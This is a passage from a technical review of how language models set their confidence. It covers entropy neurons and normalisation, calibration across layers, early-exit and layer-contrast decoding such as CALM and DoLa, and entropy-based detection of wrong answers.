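| 0 | 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.644 | 0.95 |
| 0.32 | 1.05 | 2.86, 1.90, 0.95, 0 | 0.628 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.12, 1.41, 0.71, 0 | 0.539 | 1.13 |
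| 1.73 | 2 | 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.455 | 1.25 |

The second row suggests why entropy neurons have such long output vectors. A vector at right angles to the hidden state has to be about a third as long as the hidden state to lengthen it by 5%, and that raises the entropy by only 0.03 nats.

The example assumes that the LM head, combined with the normalisation's gains, maps n to zero. It also assumes that the entries of n average zero, so LayerNorm's mean subtraction leaves n unchanged, and that the normalisation has no learned offset. An offset would contribute the same amount to the logits regardless of the hidden state's length, so shrinking the other contributions could change the ranking of tokens. In real models, the LM head's response to directions like n is small but not zero, and the top token does occasionally change.

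The assumption that an entropy neuron writes at a right angle to the hidden state does not always hold either. If the hidden state already has a large component in an ignored direction, an entropy neuron that writes in the opposite direction cancels part of it, so the hidden state gets shorter and the entropy falls instead of rising.

Researchers can easily miss this mechanism when they split the logits into contributions using a constant divisor, as Ferrando and colleagues do. An entropy neuron's contribution is then close to zero even if the neuron has a large effect on the output.

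### Separating the two routes

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing a neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text, an intervention called mean ablation. They measured the average absolute change in the loss, which is the surprisal of the token that actually comes next. If the normalisation recomputes its divisor from the altered hidden state, this change is the neuron's total effect. If the divisor keeps its original value, only the direct effect through the LM head remains. The share of the effect that runs through the normalisation is then

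1 − (direct effect / total effect)

In the example above, suppose that the average activation is zero and the next token is the one ranked first. Ablating the neuron would remove n and lower the loss from 0.79 to 0.44 nats, a total effect of 0.35. With the divisor frozen, ablation would not change the logits or the loss, so the direct effect would be zero and the share would be 1.

Stolfo and colleagues compared the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen ones on 25,600 tokens of web text. The random neurons had nearly equal total and direct effects, but the entropy neurons' direct effect was much smaller than their total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it. The normalisation accounted for around 80% of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only around 40% in Pythia and Gemma. They suspect that differences in architecture and training settings explain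 this gap, but did not test this.

These percentages are also rougher than they look because both effects are averages of absolute changes. If a neuron's direct effect raises the loss while its effect on the divisor lowers it, the direct effect can exceed the total, which makes the share negative.

Ablating a single entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B changed the entropy by only a few hundredths of a nat, averaged over ordinary text, and rarely changed the top token. The effect is much larger when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy, and the model predicted the copy with low entropy. When they held the activation of neuron 2378 down to its average from the first half, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Two of the other entropy neurons had a slight effect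 in the opposite direction.

Stolfo and colleagues also traced part of neuron 2378's activation to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token of the passage, which stops the heads from copying. The neuron's activation in the second half of the passage then fell to nearly its level in the first half.

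On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. For example, one web page misspells "mesotherapy" as "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", GPT-2 strongly predicts "otherapy", but the next token is "other". The neuron activates there and reduces the loss from the error. This helps explain why training would preserve the neuron, since a few confident errors can add more to the total loss than many small reductions in confidence.

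### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also described token-frequency neurons, which change confidence by directly shifting each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training data. When the context gives little information about the next token, these frequencies are a reasonable guess. In Pythia 410M, the output distribution was closer to the token frequencies when its entropy was higher, with a correlation of −0.63 between the entropy and the KL divergence between the two distributions.

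One such neuron, number 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, moves the output towards the token frequencies and raises the entropy. Surprisingly, it does this by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise gives them more probability than their frequency warrants. Unlike a change in the divisor, this frequency-dependent shift can reorder the tokens, so no temperature setting could reproduce it.

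### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation from GPT-2 models by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant. They did this one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning the model in between so that it could adapt. For GPT-2 Medium, the final loss on web text was only 0.03 nats higher than that of a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm.

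In the original GPT-2 Medium, mean-ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss, but in the model without LayerNorm it had no effect. That model's divisor is constant, so a last-layer neuron can affect the output only through the LM head. This confirms that these three neurons have a negligible direct effect.

The model without LayerNorm was also more confident. Its average entropy was 2.53 nats, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original ECE as 0.0019, but the confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 shows this is a misprint.) Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of entropy neurons explains the whole increase, because the rest of the network also received unnormalised inputs.

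These figures also call for caution because they compare the new model with the original GPT-2 rather than with the fine-tuned control. Fine-tuning alone lowered the control's loss on web text by 0.08 nats and weakened its entropy neurons, so it may have changed the entropy as well.

### Accuracy settles before calibration

Entropy neurons sit in the last layer, but confidence also changes in earlier layers. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to measure accuracy and ECE at every layer of four open models as they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In phi-2, accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and settled by about layer 26. ECE kept rising until layer 28, then fell until the last layer, 31. Since accuracy was nearly constant by then, the change in ECE came from the model's probabilities and not from better answers.

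The other models had a similar pattern:

| Model | Accuracy begins to rise | Accuracy settles | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | Layer 22 | Layers 25–26 | Layers 25–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 15 | Layer 17 | Layers 25–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | Layers 16–17 | Layer 24 | Layers 24–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | Layer 24 | Layer 27 | Layers 25–27 | Layers 28–31 |

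Llama-3-8B is the clearest case, because its accuracy had been stable for eight layers before ECE began to rise. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy was still improving while ECE rose, so the two changes are harder to separate. Joshi and colleagues plot the ECE curves without giving the values, so the layer ranges are more informative than any estimate of the correction's size.

This decline begins about three layers before the last feed-forward block, so entropy neurons can explain at most the end of it. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model becomes temporarily overconfident and that several layers then correct this.

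The overconfident reading at layer 28 may be a fault of the logit lens rather than overconfidence in the model. The lens leaves out the later updates, which may include the ones that keep the logits at a sensible scale. Joshi and colleagues prefer the logit lens because it needs no training, but Belrose and colleagues had already shown that its readings can be badly biased. Repeating the measurement with a tuned lens would help test this, because training the lens to match the model's output penalises overconfident readings. If the peak in ECE disappeared, an affine map per layer would be enough to correct it.

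A hidden state a few layers before the output can identify the right token with the wrong confidence. Suppose the output logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the lens gives 6, 4, 2 and 0 three layers earlier. Both distributions have the same top token, but the earlier one gives it a probability of 0.865 instead of 0.644 and has about half the entropy. If the model gave these probabilities on every question and was right 64.4% of the time, the output would be perfectly calibrated and the earlier layer would have an ECE of 0.22.

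Accuracy and top-1 agreement are therefore poor criteria for choosing a layer for measuring entropy. In this example, both would be as high at the earlier layer as at the output. The KL divergence from the output, at 0.21 nats, would reveal the difference in confidence. Software that stops the computation as soon as the top token is stable, but also uses that token's probability, risks using a value that the remaining layers would have changed.

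### Two attempts to find the mechanism

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the ignored directions explain the correction. They rebuilt phi-2's LM head without its smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of singular values, which removes the directions that least affect its output. Accuracy barely changed, and calibration sometimes improved slightly and sometimes worsened slightly. They took this as evidence that the ignored directions have a small supporting role.

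But this intervention doesn't block the main way an entropy neuron acts, which is by lengthening the hidden state before it reaches the LM head. If a direction already has almost no effect on the LM head's output, deleting it from the matrix changes almost nothing and leaves the hidden state just as long. The account of Stolfo and colleagues would therefore predict the small effect even if entropy neurons were important. A direct test would remove the component along that direction from the hidden state before the normalisation computes its divisor.

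The other attempt looked for a direction in the hidden state that controls calibration. For each of phi-2's last three layers, Joshi and colleagues took the difference between the layer's output and the previous layer's, scaled it to length 1, and averaged the three results:

c = ⅓ (c(29) + c(30) + c(31))

Adding a multiple of c to the hidden state during inference lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. The direction does not lie mainly in the part of the space that the LM head ignores, so it is not just the entropy-neuron mechanism.

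The same procedure failed in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, although all three have the late drop in ECE, so it is doubtful that adding c is a general way to adjust confidence. Even the phi-2 result could be due to the length of c rather than its direction. Adding any long vector to the hidden state increases the normalisation's divisor and shrinks the original components, which alone could reduce ECE in an overconfident layer. A random vector of the same length and a plain change of temperature would both be good controls.

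### Beyond multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions suit this work because each has one right answer that the model can give in a single token. They also make the results depend on how researchers define confidence. Joshi and colleagues define it in their main text as the highest probability in the whole vocabulary, but an appendix describes a distribution over the answer letters only. Their early layers have an accuracy of about 25%, which fits the letters-only definition. With the whole vocabulary, the top token in an early layer would usually be an unrelated word, so accuracy would be close to zero.

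Singh and colleagues observed this when they used the whole vocabulary to classify news articles. In the final layer, computing confidence from the two answer letters alone changed ECE by at most about 0.05. The choice can matter far more in the middle of the network, where the letters have little of the total probability, so confidence among four letters can be high even when entropy over the whole vocabulary is also high.

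The late correction is also harder to find on other tasks. Joshi and colleagues tested the models on judging grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and truthfulness. In phi-2, accuracy on these tasks rose gradually until layer 28, so the researchers could not separate improvements in calibration from improvements in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, phi-2 was underconfident throughout, so there was no overconfidence to correct. Llama-3-8B showed the late correction on cause and effect, but performed too poorly on the other three tasks for its calibration to be informative.

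The news study gives broader support. Singh and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on three datasets. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, ECE rose in the upper layers and fell again before the output. They took the last reading from the already normalised state, so normalising twice did not cause the drop. The size of the drop varied. The final ECE was between 0.016 and 0.070 on LUN, a dataset where the models were mostly right, and between 0.173 and 0.289 on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news on which they were right only about 60% of the time.

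The correction did not protect the models against changes in style. In the attacks, another language model rewrote fake articles in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*, and real ones in the style of tabloids. The table gives the results on LUN, averaged over four sets of rewritten articles. Average confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, so it can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE.

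| Model | Accuracy, original | ECE, original | Accuracy, rewritten | ECE, rewritten | Maximum average confidence, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that rewriting breaks the self-correction, but the last column suggests that the last layers still lowered confidence in Llama and Mistral. They report that confidence on rewritten articles stays near 0.95 through the upper layers, yet these two models must have finished at or below about 0.82. Accuracy, however, had fallen much further. Llama's average confidence on the original articles was between 0.85 and 0.89, so it dropped only a little while accuracy dropped by 38 points. A correction that lowers confidence by a similar amount for every article would produce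 this result. It would look like self-knowledge on familiar data and fail when errors became more common.

Sensational and emotional rewrites harmed calibration most, raising ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, while neutral and objective ones changed it by 0.10 at most. GPT-3.5 produced all of these rewrites, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that unusual text might disrupt the models on any task. Like the MMLU experiments, the study covers only a single answer token, here a choice between two letters, so neither shows whether the late correction occurs at every token of ordinary generated text.

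### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Even the last layer's confidence depends on the model's training. Instruction-tuned models start as base models, which learn only to predict text, and are then trained further to follow requests. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated on the meaning of their answers to open-ended questions. They grouped sampled answers by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

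The proposed explanation is that training should already have made any simple adjustment to a model's confidence that would lower its loss. This argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely each possible meaning of its answer is. The theory therefore predicts poor calibration when the model reasons step by step, because it cannot predict its final answer in advance. The experiments confirmed this and also showed that instruction tuning systematically damages calibration. These findings are about sampled answers and do not guarantee that the entropy at any one token is calibrated.

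The change can be large. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared two older models, a Pythia model of about 7 billion parameters and Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia. On questions about cause and effect, entropy fell from 1.32 for Pythia to 0.92 for Dolly, while ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.36. The Pythia models were well calibrated because they were rarely right and assigned their answers a confidence of only 30% to 35%.

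*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found the same direction of change without a matching gain in accuracy. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy over the answer choices and raised the confidence that models stated in words, on every model and benchmark tested. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a Llama model's accuracy was 82.2% both before and after tuning. Lower entropy at constant accuracy can improve calibration. If the base model had an average confidence of 70% on those questions, for example, a rise to 82% would bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. A threshold chosen on a base model still has to be measured again after tuning.

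*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that entropy neurons, which adjust confidence without changing the top token, cannot explain the difference in confidence between base and tuned models. Du and colleagues identified these neurons in base and tuned versions of Llama and Mistral models by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and selecting the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The lists for the base and tuned versions largely overlapped, and the shared neurons had similar measurements.

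That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the selection uses only the weights. How much a neuron adds to the hidden state also depends on its activation, which earlier layers determine. Instruction tuning could make an entropy neuron less active without changing its output vector. The model would then be more confident, but the list of ten neurons would stay the same.

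## Using intermediate confidence during generation: early exit and layer contrast

Some systems use intermediate distributions to choose the tokens they generate. An early-exit system takes a token from an intermediate layer and skips the rest of the network. A layer-contrast system runs the whole network, then adjusts the output distribution using one from an earlier layer. If the intermediate distributions are poor, generation is slower or the text is worse, and researchers can measure both effects.

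### Early exit in a model trained for it

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) describes CALM, an early-exit system built on Google's T5. T5 has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, each with eight layers in the main version. CALM computes a confidence score after each decoder layer. If the score reaches a threshold λ, CALM outputs that layer's top token.

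They compared three scores:

- The top-two gap is the difference between the two highest probabilities in the layer's distribution.
- Hidden-state saturation is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of this layer and the previous one. A high value means that the layer changed the direction of the hidden state very little.
- A learned classifier, which is a single linear function of the hidden state, predicts whether this layer's top token matches the last layer's.

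Other systems use the top probability. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) does so for classification tasks, after restricting the vocabulary to the possible labels.

When a token skips layers, later tokens lack some of the hidden states they need, because attention at each layer uses earlier tokens' hidden states from the layer below. CALM fills the gaps by copying the hidden state from the exit layer to the layers above. To test the copying separately from the confidence scores, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the last layer's. On news summaries, the oracle used an average of 1.53 layers per token. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was 38.24, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

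The copying works less well elsewhere. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) repeated the oracle test and found that on the SAMSum dataset, quality fell by 0.67 points for a small T5 model and 1.24 for a large one. It fell by 7.99 on Multi-News, which has long outputs. The oracle exits only when the top tokens match, so wrong confidence scores cannot explain these losses. Two hidden states can have the same top token and still differ in ways that affect later tokens.

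### Setting the threshold

A CALM user chooses a tolerance δ for the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then searches for the lowest threshold that meets it:

1. Generate texts with the full model for n sample prompts.
2. Generate them again with early exit at a high threshold, and compute the average difference D.
3. Compute exp(−2n(δ − D)²), or 1 if D is above δ. This is an upper limit on the chance of measuring a difference as low as D if the true average were above δ.
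4. If the result is at most 0.05, accept the threshold and try a slightly lower one. At the first failure, stop and use the last accepted threshold.

With a tolerance of 0.1 and 1,000 prompts, a threshold passes only if the measured difference is at most 0.061. Schuster and colleagues use a tighter formula, but the procedure is the same. If no threshold passes, CALM runs every layer.

This procedure has at least a 95% chance of finding a threshold that meets the tolerance on new prompts from the same source. The guarantee covers only the average, so individual texts can differ much more. It holds even if the confidence score is useless, but the search would then pick a high threshold and the system would save little or no time.

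CALM can also lower the threshold as the text gets longer, because an early mistake can affect more of the remaining tokens. At position t of at most N, the threshold is

λ(t) = 0.9λ + 0.1 exp(−τt/N)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, it falls from 0.82 to 0.72.

### Speed and quality

The table shows the average number of decoder layers per token and the overall speed-up at a tolerance of 0.1. The oracle did not go through the threshold search.

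| Confidence score | News summaries | English–French translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap | 5.73 layers, 1.41× | 3.35 layers, 2.01× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |
| Learned classifier | 7.16 layers, 1.42× | 5.50 layers, 2.05× | 2.59 layers, 1.10× |
| Hidden-state saturation | 8.00 layers, 1.00× | 7.68 layers, 1.00× | 2.00 layers, 1.68× |
| Oracle | 1.5 layers | 1.3 layers | 1.2 layers |

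The top-two gap used the fewest layers on all three tasks. At a tolerance of 0.25, it needed 2.62 layers for summaries and made generation 2.57 times faster. Saturation was almost useless for summaries and translation, so a hidden state that has nearly stopped changing is a poor sign that the prediction is final. The oracle's results show that the intermediate prediction usually matched the final one much earlier than any of the scores could safely detect, although part of that difference comes from the conservative threshold search.

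Early exit can increase arithmetic even when it uses fewer layers. For summaries at a tolerance of 0.1, using the top-two gap more than doubled the decoder's arithmetic because it requires a full readout at every layer. With hidden states of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,128 tokens, each readout takes about 16 million multiplications, several times as many as one layer of this small model. The system was still faster because the hardware could start the next layer during the readout. Computing entropy at every layer requires the same full readouts.

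Training is the most obvious reason why these early layers were readable. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned T5 separately on each task and added up the prediction losses of all the layers:

loss = Σ w(i) · loss(i), with w(i) = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

Training applied a loss at every layer, with more weight on the later layers, so each layer learned to produce hidden states that the shared LM head could decode. An ordinary language model has a loss only at the last layer.

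The architecture may have helped too. T5's encoder processes the prompt through all eight layers before the decoder starts, so even the first decoder layer can use a finished representation of the prompt. In a decoder-only model such as Llama, the first layer receives only token embeddings. Comparing the same T5 trained with and without the intermediate losses would separate the two explanations.

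### Early exit without the training

Most current models are decoder-only and are not trained for early exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 100 prompts per dataset. They compared the logits at each layer with the final logits, an advantage that a real early-exit system would not have. The model exited when the cosine similarity between the two passed a threshold, which they set to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most five points of accuracy.

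| Model | MMLU accuracy, full | MMLU accuracy, early exit | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% | 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% | 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest saving from early exit was 7.26% of layers, for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. That is fewer than two of its 24 layers. Llama 3 8B saved less than a tenth of a layer per token.

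Cosine similarity between logits is a poor criterion for an oracle, so these results may not be the upper bound that Wei and colleagues describe. In the four-token example, the logits 3, 2, 1 and 0 have a cosine similarity of 0.29 with their reversal. Adding 10 to every logit raises it to 0.98, although neither probability distribution changes and their top tokens still differ. An oracle that checked the top token directly, as CALM's did, might skip more layers. The Qwen2 row also looks unreliable, because 24% is about chance level on questions with four options.

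The evidence for a steady decline across model generations is mixed. Wei and colleagues score each model by combining similarity to the final logits with the share of layers skipped, averaged over all possible exits. The score fell from 0.52 for Llama 2 to 0.46 for Llama 3, but rose from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.51 for Qwen3. GPT-OSS, one of the newer models, had the highest score of the six, at 0.59.

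### Contrasting two layers: DoLa

*DoLa* (Decoding by Contrasting Layers; Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the difference between an early layer's next-token distribution and the final one to make answers more factual. It gives higher scores to tokens whose probability has risen between the two. For example, when asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may favour "Seattle" at every layer because it is a plausible continuation, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises only in the later layers.

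For every token it generates, DoLa follows these steps:

1. Run the whole model and compute the output distribution p.
2. Apply the LM head to the hidden states of a set of earlier layers to get a distribution q(j) for each layer j.
3. Select the layer M whose distribution has the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from p.
4. Discard every token whose probability in p is less than a fraction α of the top token's probability. The usual value of α is 0.1.
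5. Give each remaining token v the score F(v) = log p(v) − log q(M)(v), and apply softmax to the scores.

The new probabilities are proportional to p(v)/q(M)(v). Suppose the output gives "Seattle" 0.5, "Olympia" 0.4 and "Spokane" 0.01, while the selected layer gives them 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0001. The ratios are 1, 8 and 100. Step 4 removes "Spokane", whose output probability is below the cutoff of 0.05, leaving "Olympia" with a new probability of 8/9. Without that step, "Spokane" would have had the highest new probability because it has the largest ratio.

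Chuang and colleagues divided the layers into ranges, considered only the even-numbered layers in each, and used validation data to choose one range per task. The 32-layer LLaMA-7B had two ranges, layers 0–15 and 16–31, where layer 0 is the token embedding. The 80-layer LLaMA-65B had four ranges of 20 layers. The highest range worked best on TruthfulQA, and the lowest worked best on GSM8K and on FACTOR, a test in which the model must pick the factual continuation of a passage.

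When the next token was part of a name, the layer with the largest divergence was at or above layer 20 in 59% of cases. For other tokens, it was layer 0 in 76% of cases. Chuang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps adding factual information in its upper layers. The pattern could also mean that names are simply harder to predict, for example because they are rare.

In the original experiments with four LLaMA models, DoLa raised the share of open-ended TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. It also raised accuracy on FACTOR by 0.2 to 3.7 points, and generation took only 1% to 8% longer. DoLa helped MPT-7B too, but it made GPT-2 Medium much worse on FACTOR, where accuracy on the news questions fell from 41.0% to 22.2%.

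One of the paper's controls casts doubt on this explanation. Always contrasting with layer 0 gave most of the improvement on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. On LLaMA-7B, one of the scores rose from 40.6 to 61.7, compared with 63.8 for the full method. Layer 0 depends only on the latest token, not on the question, so most of this gain did not require an early layer that favors a plausible but less factual answer.

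### Replications of DoLa

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models and found clear TruthfulQA gains only for the original LLaMA and Pythia. They also found that the multiple-choice scoring favored longer answers. Chuang and colleagues had omitted the softmax in step 5 because results were better without it. This made every token's score positive, so each additional token raised an answer's total score.

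To show the size of this effect, Da Silva and colleagues shifted a model's ordinary logits to make them positive, added 20 to each, and scored the answers without softmax. With softmax, adding the same constant to every logit would not change the scores. The table shows how often the correct answer got the highest score.

| Model | Ordinary scoring | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Ordinary logits plus 20, without softmax |
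|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.7% | 31.8% | 31.6% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5% | 28.9% | 32.1% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0% | 31.7% | 33.2% | 34.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 22.5% | 26.1% | 29.6% | 30.2% |

A bias towards long answers was therefore enough to match or beat DoLa on all four models. That bias does not explain the second column for LLaMA 7B, where the gain remains with softmax. But that gain required α = 0, which switches off step 4. With the usual α = 0.1, the result was 25.5%, slightly below ordinary scoring. Chuang and colleagues report 31.9% with softmax, so the two groups disagree about this setting. Da Silva and colleagues also picked the best settings by the same score they report, which should have favoured DoLa.

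One proposed explanation for DoLa's failure is that the probabilities of right and wrong answers start to rise at the same layer, so contrasting the final layer with an earlier one doesn't favor the right answer.

*PruneCD* (2025) gives a more basic explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the early distributions that DoLa used had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the output distribution. If these entropies are in nats, the early distributions were almost uniform, because the maximum for the model's 128,256 tokens is 11.76 nats. Subtracting the logarithm of a uniform distribution shifts every score by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities after softmax. DoLa then returns the output distribution, apart from the tokens discarded in step 4. This would explain why DoLa and ordinary scoring gave nearly identical results for Llama 3 8B when step 4 was switched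 off.

The selection rule makes this more likely. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a sharp distribution and a uniform one is close to its maximum, log 2, so the rule tends to pick an uninformative layer if one is available. *PruneCD* found that DoLa often selected the earliest layer it could. The flat distributions may be an error, because the formulas in *DoLa* omit the final normalisation for intermediate layers. Without it, hidden states with small norms produce small logits and high entropy. Repeating the test with the normalisation would show whether its absence is the cause.

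Later results remain mixed. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DoLa raised a multiple-choice TruthfulQA score for Gemma-7B from 31.5 to 36.8, but that contrastive methods reduced Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on FACTOR. On a poster, Chuang and colleagues list vision-language models and models fine-tuned for factuality among the successful applications, but Da Silva and colleagues cite follow-up work that found little or no improvement in fine-tuned models. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that no single layer is right for every token, and instead measures how each token's probability grows across the layers.

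*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested layer contrast on confident wrong answers, where it would be most useful. It tried 24 configurations on Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. Among the configurations that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, the best corrected only two to four more answers than it made wrong. With a strong contrast at layer 35, the Qwen model kept only 1% of its correct answers.

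### Extra computation when the output is uncertain

Storaï and Hwang's method, HARP, runs a model a second time when the model's output entropy is above 1 bit. For the second run, it sets a random 20% of the entries in the input embeddings to zero. It then averages the logits from the two runs and chooses the next token from the average. HARP does not use intermediate distributions.

Storaï and Hwang tested HARP on three instruction-tuned models and five datasets, using both greedy decoding and sampling. Scores rose in 25 of the 30 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three. HARP took 16% to 29% longer than ordinary generation. Beam search, which develops several candidate texts in parallel, took about three times as long.

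Many of HARP's gains are small. On GSM8K, greedy accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 76.88% to 78.39%. These percentages fit a sample of 199 questions, which would mean HARP solved three more problems. The largest gain was 5.71 points, for Phi 3.5 Mini with sampling on MMLU Pro, a version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. With greedy decoding, the largest was 5.16 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the entropy trigger and the second run. Triggering the same number of second runs at random positions would show how much the entropy contributes.

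An unreliable uncertainty estimate does less harm in HARP than in early exit. If the entropy is high when the model is right, HARP usually just wastes time on a second run, though averaging the logits can occasionally replace a correct token. If the entropy is low when the model is wrong, HARP leaves the output unchanged. An early-exit system whose confidence estimate is wrongly high outputs a token that the full model would not have chosen, and every later token then uses the copied hidden states.

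### When early confidence predicts the output

In CALM, confidence at an early layer predicted agreement with the output well enough to skip more than half of the decoder in translation at a tolerance of 0.1. It was less useful for finding the remaining disagreements. The learned classifier's F1 score for detecting them in summaries fell from 0.62 at layer 1 to 0.37 at layer 7. Part of this fall is expected, because disagreements become rarer near the output. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of disagreements and wrongly flags 10% of agreements has an F1 of 0.84 when half the tokens disagree, but 0.43 when only 5% do.

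Ordinary training seems to make early layers less similar to the output. Wei and colleagues found that the logits of Pythia-12B's middle layers became less similar to the final ones over the course of pretraining. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B reached similarity at a later layer than the base model. Both results are about similarity, so they do not directly show how often a confident early readout is wrong. But BLOOM's early layers confidently return the input token, so an untrained readout can be confident without agreeing with the output.

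High confidence at an early layer is good evidence of agreement with the final layer only if the model was trained to make predictions at that early layer, or if someone has measured the agreement for that model and task. Even then, it predicts the final top token better than it predicts the final entropy, because the last layers can still change the probabilities after the top token has stopped changing.

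## Detecting wrong answers from layer-by-layer entropy: TriLens and its rivals

Confidence at a single layer is unreliable, but a classifier might still learn which patterns of entropy across the layers go with wrong answers. Ali and colleagues tried this, but their profiles separated right from wrong multiple-choice answers with an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.74. *TriLens* uses three entropies per layer instead of one and reaches an average AUROC of 0.91 on question answering. That result is hard to interpret, because the simple scores in the comparison are weak and many of the answers were not written by the models.

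### Three entropies per layer

At every layer, TriLens sends the attention output, the feed-forward output and the resulting residual stream separately through the model's final normalisation and LM head, and keeps only the entropy of each next-token distribution. This gives 84 numbers for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, 96 for Llama-3-8B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B. A small neural network, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, turns these numbers into a score.

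The method needs little memory because the program discards each distribution after computing its entropy. Storing all 96 distributions for Llama would take about 49 MB per token. But the method needs a lot of arithmetic. Llama's LM head has about 525 million entries, and multiplying by it 96 times takes roughly six times as much arithmetic as an ordinary pass of one token through the model. The extra computation is small if the program reads only one token per answer, but becomes large if it reads every token.

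The published formula omits two steps in Gemma 2, which normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream and soft-caps its logits. If the code also omits the soft cap, its entropies for this model are too low, but a classifier could still learn from them.

### What an isolated block output shows

The readings from the residual stream are ordinary logit-lens distributions, but those from single blocks need a different interpretation. The model adds a block's output to the residual stream before applying the LM head, so the block's effect on the prediction depends on the lengths of both vectors. Projecting the output alone loses information about how much the block contributes, because the final normalisation removes the vector's length.

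In a toy model, for example, the residual stream is (10, 0) before the block. The final normalisation is RMSNorm with gains of 1, and the two normalised entries are the logits of tokens A and B.

| Block output | Probability of B, block output alone | Probability of B before the block | Probability of B after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1) | 0.804 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| (0, 1) | 0.804 | 0.196 | 0.220 |
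| (0, 10) | 0.804 | 0.196 | 0.500 |

The distribution read from the block's output alone is the same in every row, with an entropy of 0.49 nats. Yet the smallest output hardly affects the prediction, while the largest makes the two tokens equally likely. The TriLens paper therefore calls such a distribution a "readout preference" of the block rather than a next-token prediction.

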